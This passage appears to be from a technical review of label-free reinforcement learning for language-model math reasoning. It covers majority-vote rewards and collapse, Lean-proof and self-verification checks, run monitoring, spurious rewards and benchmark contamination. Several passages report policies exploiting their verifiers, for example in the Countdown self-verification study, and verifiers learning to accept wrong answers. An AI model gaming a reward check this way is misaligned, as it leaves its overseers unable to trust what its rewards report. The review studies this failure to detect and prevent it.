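to the training objective, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of the answer + over a batch. The bonus is largest when the policy uses both answers equally often. It therefore resists the shared push that moves all problems towards one answer, while leaving the policy free to become confident on each problem.

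How strong must it be? For a small imbalance, the growth rate of the shared push is proportional to

$$\langle F' \rangle - 4\beta\,\langle p(1-p)\rangle^2$$

where $F'$ is the slope of the drift towards the more likely answer and the brackets denote averages over problems. Growth is fastest relative to the bonus when the policy is undecided. At $p=0.5$, the slope is 1/8 and the second term is $\beta/4$, so the push shrinks if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. In simulations, no run above this threshold collapsed, whatever the number of problems. In the small Transformer, though, the bonus kept the answers balanced without preserving accuracy, because other shared directions took over.

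The bonus depends only on the mix of answers in a batch. If a batch contains the divisor problem, whose answer is 24, and another problem whose answer is 12, a policy that swaps the two answers gets the same bonus as one that answers both correctly. Telling these policies apart requires outside evidence, such as a checked proof or a trained verifier. Ding also warns against using the bonus when the true answers are very unevenly distributed.

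### Has collapse gone, or only been delayed?

The gains below are differences in average pass@1. They come from different sets of benchmarks, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Training problems | Length of training | Gain over TTRL, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen labels, in Yu and colleagues' runs | 14,000 from DAPO | Set to 20 passes | About 1 and 2 |
| RESTRAIN | 14,000 from DAPO | Set to 20 passes | 9 and 5 |
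| Co-rewarding-I | 14,000 from DAPO | 2 passes | 0 to 3 |
| Dual Consensus | 14,000 from DAPO | 2 passes | 1 to 4 |
| SCOPE | Test sets of 30 to 500 | Not reported | 2 to 4 |
| TTVS | Test sets of 30 to 500 | 10 to 40 passes | 1 to 8 |
| EVOL-RL, in the SCOPE experiments | Test sets of 30 to 500 | Not reported | 0 |

The runs on test sets provide almost no evidence about collapse, because plain majority voting is often stable on sets this small. SCOPE and TTVS may therefore improve accuracy without making collapse any less likely when training on a large collection.

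Du and colleagues used a large collection of problems, but in batches of 128, so two passes took only about 220 steps. TTRL, the baseline, also left all three of their models scoring higher than before training. Since its final scores showed no collapse, these runs can't show that Dual Consensus or Co-rewarding-I prevents collapse. The most stable settings for plain voting in the experiments by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before failing, and a method that only postponed the same failure would look just as good at step 220.

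The best evidence of a delay comes from RESTRAIN. Yu and colleagues found that, with Qwen3-4B-Base, TTRL improved and then collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN kept improving under the same conditions. Part of RESTRAIN's higher accuracy may come from learning for longer without collapsing.

RESTRAIN's own ablation shows that a stable training curve can be misleading. Without the fixed problem weights, the model learned slightly faster at first and seemed stable until accuracy dropped sharply after 1,500 steps. When the weights came from the current policy instead of the starting model, training collapsed after only about 100 steps. The complete method stayed stable past the point where the version without weights failed, but it could still fail the same way later.

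The case for frozen labels rests more on how the reward works than on how long the runs lasted. While the labels stay frozen, they don't change with the policy, so the policy has no incentive for the most familiar kind of collapse. It could still fail in other ways, such as by learning the starting model's mistakes so thoroughly that accuracy falls on new problems. A fair test would train one model with plain voting and another with frozen labels on the same large collection of problems until the plain-voting model collapsed, then continue the frozen-label run for several times as long.

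## Checking the majority answer by proof or by a trained verifier

If 14 of 16 rollouts give 12 as the number of divisors of 360, counting the votes differently is unlikely to recover the correct answer, 24. Another approach uses the vote only to propose an answer, then rewards the rollouts that gave it only if the answer passes a separate check. This helps to the extent that the check makes different mistakes from the policy.

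### JURY-RL

In JURY-RL, which Chen, Fu and colleagues released in April 2026, the check is a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. One training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for each of 128 problems. The most common answer to each problem becomes the proposal.
2. A translation model turns the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, such as "360 has exactly 12 positive divisors". It writes up to eight versions, and a second model selects one that matches the original problem.
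3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement and stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof.
4. If Lean accepts one, rollouts with the proposed answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
5. If no attempt succeeds, the trainer discards the proposal and applies a fallback rule called ResZero.

The three helper models have 32 billion parameters each and are separate from the policy. A false statement has no proof, so the answer 12 can receive the reward in step 4 only if the translation is wrong. But an answer without a proof isn't necessarily wrong, because the prover also fails on some true statements.

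### ResZero on a group of eight

ResZero still gives the policy something to learn from when there is no proof. Let $M$ be the rollouts that gave the proposed answer, $\alpha$ their share of the group, and $R$ the remaining rollouts. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if } i \in M\\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar z) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if } i \in R \end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the share of the *other* rollouts in $R$ that agree with rollout $i$, and $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$ over $R$. The constant $c$ sets the penalty for the proposal, and Chen and colleagues used $c = 0.01$.

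Suppose four rollouts answer 12, three answer 24 and one answers 18, and the prover finds no proof for 12. Then $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\bar z = 0.5$.

| Answer | Rollouts | $z_i$ | ResZero reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage under a plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | – | −0.0025 | −0.02 | +1.00 |
| 24 | 3 | 2/3 | +0.0858 | +0.84 | −1.00 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | −0.2475 | −2.42 | −1.00 |

The eight rewards sum to zero. The update now favours 24, but it hardly penalizes 12 and puts most of the penalty on the single rollout that answered 18. ResZero in effect takes a second vote among the losing answers, so if 18 were correct, it would fare worse than under a plain vote. The runner-up is also usually wrong, since Chen and colleagues found that when the proposal was wrong, 78% to 85% of groups had no correct rollout.

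When a group has only two different answers, ResZero exactly reverses the plain vote. If 14 rollouts give 12 and two give the correct answer, 24, each correct rollout gets +2.65 instead of −2.65, whatever the value of $c$. The reversal is harmful when the proposal is correct but the prover fails, because the two wrong rollouts then get +2.65. Like a plain vote, ResZero gives no signal when all the rollouts agree.

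### Results and cost

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems for six passes. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
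| Proof, otherwise zero | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answers from a 72B model | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on correct answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the two methods tie only when a general-knowledge benchmark is included. In the same results, JURY-RL averages 46.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks, and training on correct answers averages 48.4%. A separate summary in the paper puts JURY-RL ahead on these five, by 48.1% to 46.6%, without explaining why the figures differ.

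In the third row, the trainer rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean accepts a proof, so the proof has no effect. This run should therefore match plain majority voting, yet it scored 4 and 7 points lower on the two Qwen models. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that rewarding unverified majorities is harmful. Unless the code differs in some way they don't describe, the gap instead shows how much results can vary between two runs of the same method. It is larger than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting, which is only 0.9 to 2.8 points.

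The results for variety are more encouraging. For $k$ between 4 and 16, average pass@k on the mathematics benchmarks was 2.5 to 7 points higher than with majority voting, and also higher than with correct answers.

In a test-time run on Qwen2.5-14B, JURY-RL averaged 49.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 46.2% for majority voting. About three quarters of this 3.6-point gain comes from solving four more problems across AIME 2024 and 2025.

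Checking 128 new answers adds about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 100. The trainer stores each verdict, so checking takes less time as the policy repeats earlier answers. Anyone who can run three 32-billion-parameter models could also have a large model solve the problems. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-72B, and using its answers worked about as well as JURY-RL on the two smaller models.

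### When the translation is wrong

Lean checks the translated statement, not the original problem. If the translated problem were only to count the divisors of 360 that are multiples of 6, Lean would correctly accept a proof that there are 12. A translation with contradictory assumptions is worse, because it makes every answer provable.

The translation model produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. Failing to produce a valid statement is fairly safe, because it leads to ResZero rather than a false reward. Mistranslations that pass the matching check are more dangerous, and on MATH-500, 12.3% of the translations that the matching model approved did not match the problem.

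Overall, 84.5% of the answers that passed the Lean check were correct, and 88.0% of correct answers passed. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge without Lean, accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. In one case, it assumed that $x=y$ when checking the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ and reached the wrong verdict. The maximum is 1,152, at $x=8$ and $y=6$.

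In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of proposals that passed rose from 53.0% to 70.7%, while the share that were correct rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. Some wrong proposals must have passed, because more passed than were correct. If the overall rates apply to this run, about 17% of wrong majorities passed at the start and about 34% at the end. Such an increase would make sense, because passing the check earns a wrong answer a reward it usually wouldn't get otherwise.

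*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses ordinary code instead of proofs. A language model turns each rollout's reasoning into a short Python program, and a rollout gets extra votes if the program's output matches its answer. On AIME 2024, this raised accuracy over TTRL from 15.8% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 36.4% to 40.0% for Qwen3-4B. The check misses an error if the program repeats it. For example, if a rollout counts the divisors of 360 but omits the factor 5, it computes (3+1)(2+1) = 12. A program that copies this calculation confirms the wrong answer, whereas one that counts the divisors directly returns 24.

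### CoVerRL

Proof checking requires problems that a model can translate into Lean. A cheaper option is to have the policy check its own solutions. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, train one model as both generator and verifier:

1. As generator, the model writes 32 solutions, and the trainer finds the majority answer.
2. As verifier, it checks up to eight of the majority solutions step by step and judges each one correct or wrong. The trainer drops the problem unless more than half of these verdicts are "correct".
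3. The verifier also judges a solution with the least common answer, the same number of times.
4. For each solution judged wrong, the generator writes six revisions.
5. The trainer rewards solutions and revisions that reach the majority answer. It rewards the verifier for accepting the majority answer and for rejecting the least common one.

Pan and colleagues compared this with TTRL after two passes through the MATH training set. The table gives average accuracy over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA.

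| Model | TTRL, first answer | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The reported gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points compare accuracy after both models have had a chance to check and revise their answers, something TTRL never trained its models to do. On first answers, the gains are 2.7 to 3.8 points.

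Part of that gain doesn't require a verifier. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TTRL averaged 35.2% when the trainer dropped problems whose majority answer had less than 20% of the votes. CoVerRL also used a looser limit on how far each update can raise a token's probability, and its average fell from 36.9% to 34.4% with the standard limit. TTRL collapsed with the looser limit, so the two methods can't be compared fairly at that setting.

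### How independent is the verifier?

On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. But if the model was judging its own first answers, much of the rise comes from better answers. After training, 76.8% of first answers were correct, so a verifier that accepted every answer would score 76.8%.

The share of wrong solutions that the verifier catches is more informative. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this share rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, so the verifier improved but still accepted about half of the wrong solutions. It rejected about 5% of correct solutions.

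Progress is difficult because of how the verdicts are rewarded. Suppose the correct answer is 24, but 12 wins the vote and five of eight verdicts accept it. The five wrong verdicts get an advantage of +0.77 and the three right ones get −1.29. If most of the verdicts had rejected 12, the trainer would have dropped the problem without rewarding any of them. The verifier therefore never receives a reward for rejecting a wrong majority answer. It can learn to do so only indirectly, by rejecting the least common answers, which may include 24.

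One of Pan and colleagues' examples shows how the two roles can share a mistake. The correct angle between the lines $2x=3y=-z$ and $6x=-y=-4z$ is 90°. The generator drops a minus sign, calculates an angle of about 115°, and then answers 120°. The verifier repeats the calculation with the same error and rejects 120° because it doesn't match the calculated angle. If the generator had answered 115°, the verifier would probably have accepted it.

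Some evidence suggests a more general skill. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 58.6 to 70.0 on RewardBench, which tests how well models judge responses written by others. Training the verifier also mattered, because with a frozen verifier, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 33.4% on first answers, almost the same as with TTRL.

Verifier training can fail too. When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an earlier verify-and-revise method that didn't balance accepted and rejected examples, the verifier learned to reject everything. The model's accuracy then fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

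Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, compared majority-vote labels with labels from a verifier that has the same weights as the generator. The verifier's labels were over 5 points more accurate when the vote was badly split, but no more accurate when nearly all the solutions agreed. Li and colleagues conclude that large majorities are already reliable, so their method uses the verifier for labeling only when the majority is small. But the verifier would also fail to improve on large majorities if it shared the generator's confident mistakes, and accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

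### Self-verification on Countdown puzzles

A model may check its own work more reliably when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this with Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. The solver has to search for an expression but can check it with simple arithmetic.

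He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged it true or false, without any vote. Both models did better this way than with a reward for confident text. Reward accuracy dropped near step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. The true success rate rose throughout.

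The paper's description of the reward is ambiguous. In one place, it says "the ground truth scoring function" computes reward scores, which would make this ordinary training with correct rewards. Elsewhere, it describes the model's own verdict as the training reward. The second reading is almost certainly right, because with exact rewards, reward accuracy would have stayed at 100% instead of dipping. The scoring function probably supplied the rewards for the comparison run with correct answers and measured accuracy in the other runs. Anyone repeating the experiment should confirm this in the code.

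A reward accuracy just above 50% is also weak evidence of good checking. A verifier that approved every solution would reach 70% reward accuracy once the policy solved 70% of the puzzles. The prompt also mattered for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both and improved from over 60% to over 80%.

### Which check depends least on the policy?

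JURY-RL's check depends least on the policy. The policy chooses which answer to propose, but other models translate and prove it, and the proposal passes only if Lean verifies the proof. When a proposal doesn't pass, JURY-RL falls back on ResZero, which bases rewards on the policy's own votes. In the Qwen2.5-7B run, this happened for 47% of groups at the start and 29% at the end.

Countdown self-verification comes second. The policy judges its own solutions, so training can change the judge, but the check is arithmetic that the model can do without knowing how to solve the puzzle. A short program could do the same check without the policy.

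Of these checks, CoVerRL's depends most on the policy, because the same weights write and judge the solutions, and the votes also supply the verifier's training targets. It also lacks the ten labelled problems that ZeroCoder uses to recalibrate its selector. The limited error rates available are consistent with this ranking. At the start of training, about 78% of wrong solutions passed CoVerRL's verifier, compared with an estimated 17% of wrong majorities that passed JURY-RL's proof check, although the models differed. The paper on Countdown gives no comparable figure.

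## Monitoring a run and judging a reported gain

A run can start to lose accuracy under any of these rewards, and the trainer has to notice without a full answer key. Someone reading another team's results has to work out how much of a reported gain came from the votes.

### Why a rising reward proves little

A rising consensus reward is not evidence of rising accuracy, because each update makes the majority answer more common whether or not it is correct. He and colleagues saw the reward rise both in runs where accuracy held up and in runs where the policy collapsed.

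Before training raises the agreement among sampled answers, that agreement carries some information about correctness. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for 64 responses from Qwen2.5-3B to each MATH-500 problem. Answers with a large share of the votes were generally correct, those with a small share were mostly wrong, and those in between could be right or wrong.

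### Signals that need no labels

Zuo and colleagues tracked entropy, the consensus reward, and the share of samples that gave the most common answer, partly to choose a checkpoint. The reward and the share are both highest when the policy has collapsed, so choosing the checkpoint that maximizes either one risks selecting a collapsed policy. Sudden changes in these metrics are more useful than high values.

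| Signal | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus reward | A sudden jump | A gradual decline |
| KL divergence from the starting model | A sudden jump | Wrong answers learned on a few problems |
| Final answers to unrelated prompts | One answer takes a growing share | Wrong answers that differ between prompts |
| Response length | Almost no working, or text up to the token limit | Wrong answers of normal length |
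| Token entropy | A sharp rise, or no fall at all | Fluent, confident errors |

In the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward and the KL divergence jumped just as accuracy began to fall. These signals therefore come too late to prevent the fall, and the trainer needs saved checkpoints to go back to. A fixed limit on KL divergence would be hard to choose, because the divergence differed by only a factor of about two between the stable run on 32 problems and the collapsing run on 512, both by He and colleagues.

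Checking whether a model repeats the same answer across problems takes little compute. The trainer collects one final answer for each problem in a batch, records the share of the most common one, and compares it with the share at the start of the run. This baseline is needed because some answers, such as 1 and 2, are common in any collection of problems. The check would still miss a failure like that of Peize Ding's small Transformer, which kept its answers balanced.

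Length and entropy are ambiguous signals because they change in healthy runs too. Majority voting usually lowers token entropy, so a sharp rise is a bad sign, as in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run. When they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, entropy did not rise sharply, and the KL divergence ended only slightly above that of a run that used correct answers.

A policy that writes clear solutions with consistent errors can pass every one of these checks.

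### Stopping early with a few labels

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. At the step chosen this way, accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC was close to its best. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out sets, so any of them would have worked for choosing when to stop.

Running the check with one response to each of the 174 problems takes about a third of the sampling in a single training step, which used 512 rollouts. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.8 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse easily but too large to locate the peak exactly. Sampling more responses per problem would help locate it more precisely.

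All of these sets contain competition mathematics, so the peak might fall elsewhere for science questions or code. Early stopping also preserves only what the run has already gained, which on DAPO was less than training with correct answers eventually gained.

Choosing the best of many noisy checkpoints inflates its score on the set used to choose it, so a fair report gives the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on a different set. Shafayat and colleagues don't fully meet this standard when they compare peak accuracies, because they read the peaks from the test curves.

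### Was the starting score too low?

Part of TTRL's large gain on the easiest level of MATH-500 probably came from responses no longer being cut off at the 3,072-token limit. The average response length on that level fell from 2,339 tokens before training to 624 after. If every response before training had either reached the limit or taken 624 tokens, about 70% would have reached it. The same rough estimate gives 37% for the hardest level, where the average after training was 985 tokens. This difference may be one reason the easy problems improved so much more.

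The estimate is rough, but anyone with the responses can replace it with a count. The useful figures are the share of responses that end with a readable answer and the accuracy of those answers. If only the share rises, the model has learned to finish its responses.

The prompt also changes the starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the standard text that wraps a user's message, than without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the model's score without the template. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made the same model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python". Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

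Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since that is easy to try. *Spurious Rewards* is on their list, so the gains below may also be inflated.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

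Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on a separate set of mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. For the majority reward, they took the votes once, before training. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only problems with a wrong majority and rewarded responses that matched it. The random reward was a coin toss. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

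| Response gets the reward if | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| It is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| It matches the majority | +27.1 | – |
| It matches a wrong majority | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss says so | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| It contains a boxed answer | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost four fifths of the gain from rewarding majority votes on MATH-500. If a paper reports a gain of 20 points on this model and benchmark, the votes may have contributed very little. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

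The measure $J$ that Rad and colleagues derived is zero for random rewards, because correct and wrong responses are equally likely to be rewarded, so random rewards shouldn't help. Shao and colleagues attribute the observed gains to GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token that starts at 10% gets no further push once it reaches 12%, while a token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Likely tokens therefore keep more of their upward pushes, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

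One such habit, writing Python code without running it, is useful for this model. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its responses, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, this share did not rise within 650 steps. However, runs without the limit varied widely between random seeds, and some improved by chance, so the test isn't conclusive.

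On Llama and OLMo models, the wrong and random rewards mostly gave no gain or lowered performance. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL for 100 steps on several models and saw gains only on Qwen, with few exceptions. In contrast, Zuo and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500. Differences in prompts and settings may explain the conflict, but it remains unresolved.

The effect isn't confined to Qwen, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that flawed rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations for the effect (the limit on updates, test problems in the pretraining data, and the strength of the original model) and calls the question open.

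### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues tested for memorized problems by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The table gives the success rate in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
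| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given only those partial problems from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, which is strong evidence that its pretraining data included the benchmark or close copies of it. The evidence for TTRL's mathematical gains comes from the first three benchmarks. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern for the newer Qwen3-8B.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions to test training without memorized problems, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. They conclude that memorization explains the gains on MATH-500 from flawed rewards.

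That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to majority votes, because most majority answers on an easy benchmark are right, whereas a random reward has no relation to correctness. The gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues also suggest that votes can provide a real signal, even on a model that would improve with random rewards. But a higher score on MATH-500 can't show how much of the gain came from that signal and how much would have occurred with random rewards, so a comparison needs a run with random rewards and a benchmark newer than the model.

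### Learning the format

Another explanation is that early training mostly teaches the model to present its answers in the expected format. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, produced a gain of 13.8 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that contained random tokens in place of a problem, along with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line. In the most successful run, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, though a gain that large may not be typical. The outcome was very different without the instruction.

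He et al. reply that format learning can't be used to predict which models will improve and which will collapse. They also report that TTRL's pass@1 after training was higher than the starting model's majority-vote accuracy over 1,024 samples, at 48.9% against 37.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 68.1% against 50.8% for the 7B model. They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to Zuo et al.'s results on AMC, so the label is probably wrong.

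A majority vote over many responses is a good baseline here because it can still be right when many of them are badly formatted. If the program counts only the readable responses and most of those are right, the vote is right even when only a tenth of all responses are readable.

Even if a trained model scores higher than the starting model's majority vote, that doesn't prove that training on votes taught it mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained a model with random rewards, and it reached about 70.8% on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues measured 66.4% for the same starting model with a majority vote over 64 samples. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so the comparison only suggests that random rewards can produce such a gain.

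### Choosing the baseline

Measuring with maj@n instead of pass@1 can halve a reported gain. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 by 36.7 points. The trained model's pass@1 is only 17.0 points above the starting model's maj@64, and maj@64 itself rose by 18.8 points. The 36.7-point gain is relevant to someone who can generate only one response per question, and the 18.8-point gain to someone who can generate 64 and take the majority answer.

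Accuracy on the training problems is the right measure if the aim is to solve a fixed list of problems, but it gives little evidence of how the model will do on new ones. Accuracy on held-out problems is a better measure of that. Pass@k at 16 or more attempts is also worth checking, since training on majority votes often lowers it.

### Working through a gain of 211%

TTRL's best-known result is a 211% relative gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, where pass@1 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. That is 27.3 points, or about 8.2 of the 30 problems. With greedy decoding, the model went from solving 5 problems to solving 13. This absolute gain is nearly the same, but the relative gain is about 160% because the starting score was higher.

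If the 30 problems are a sample of similar problems, the standard error of the final score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.433 \times 0.567}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 points. The error of the gain depends on how many problems the model gained, $g$, and how many it lost, $l$:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{g+l}{n} - \left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2}$$

If the model solved eight new problems and lost none, the standard error is 8.1 points and the 95% range is roughly 11 to 42 points. If it solved ten new problems and lost two, the range is 6 to 47 points. An improvement is therefore likely, but its size on another set of AIME problems is very uncertain.

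More responses per problem or more training runs wouldn't narrow these ranges much, because the problems would still be the same 30. They would help show whether the model reliably improved on these problems, and the evidence for that is already good. With 16 responses to each problem, sampling adds an error of at most 2.2 points to the final score, and three repeat runs differed by no more than one problem.

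The other questions apply to the same result as follows.

| Question | Answer for this result |
|---|---|
| Did truncation or format lower the starting score? | Possibly, since responses stopped at 3,072 tokens |
| How much better is it than the starting model's vote? | About one problem, because the first votes were right on 37% |
| Did the model train on the test problems? | Yes, in 80 passes |
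| Had it seen them before? | It could complete 6 of the 30 from their first 60% |
| What can a random reward achieve? | 10.2 points, or three problems, after training on other data |
| What happened to pass@k? | Unknown, but pass@16 halved in Zhou and colleagues' similar run with Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Does another model family improve? | Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.4 points, or fewer than two problems |

The comparison with majority voting does the most to change how large the gain from training looks, because voting with the untrained model would have given about seven of the eight extra correct answers.

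A stronger test would use more problems, all newer than the model and kept out of training. At 40% accuracy, about 270 problems would bring the standard error of a score down to 3 points.
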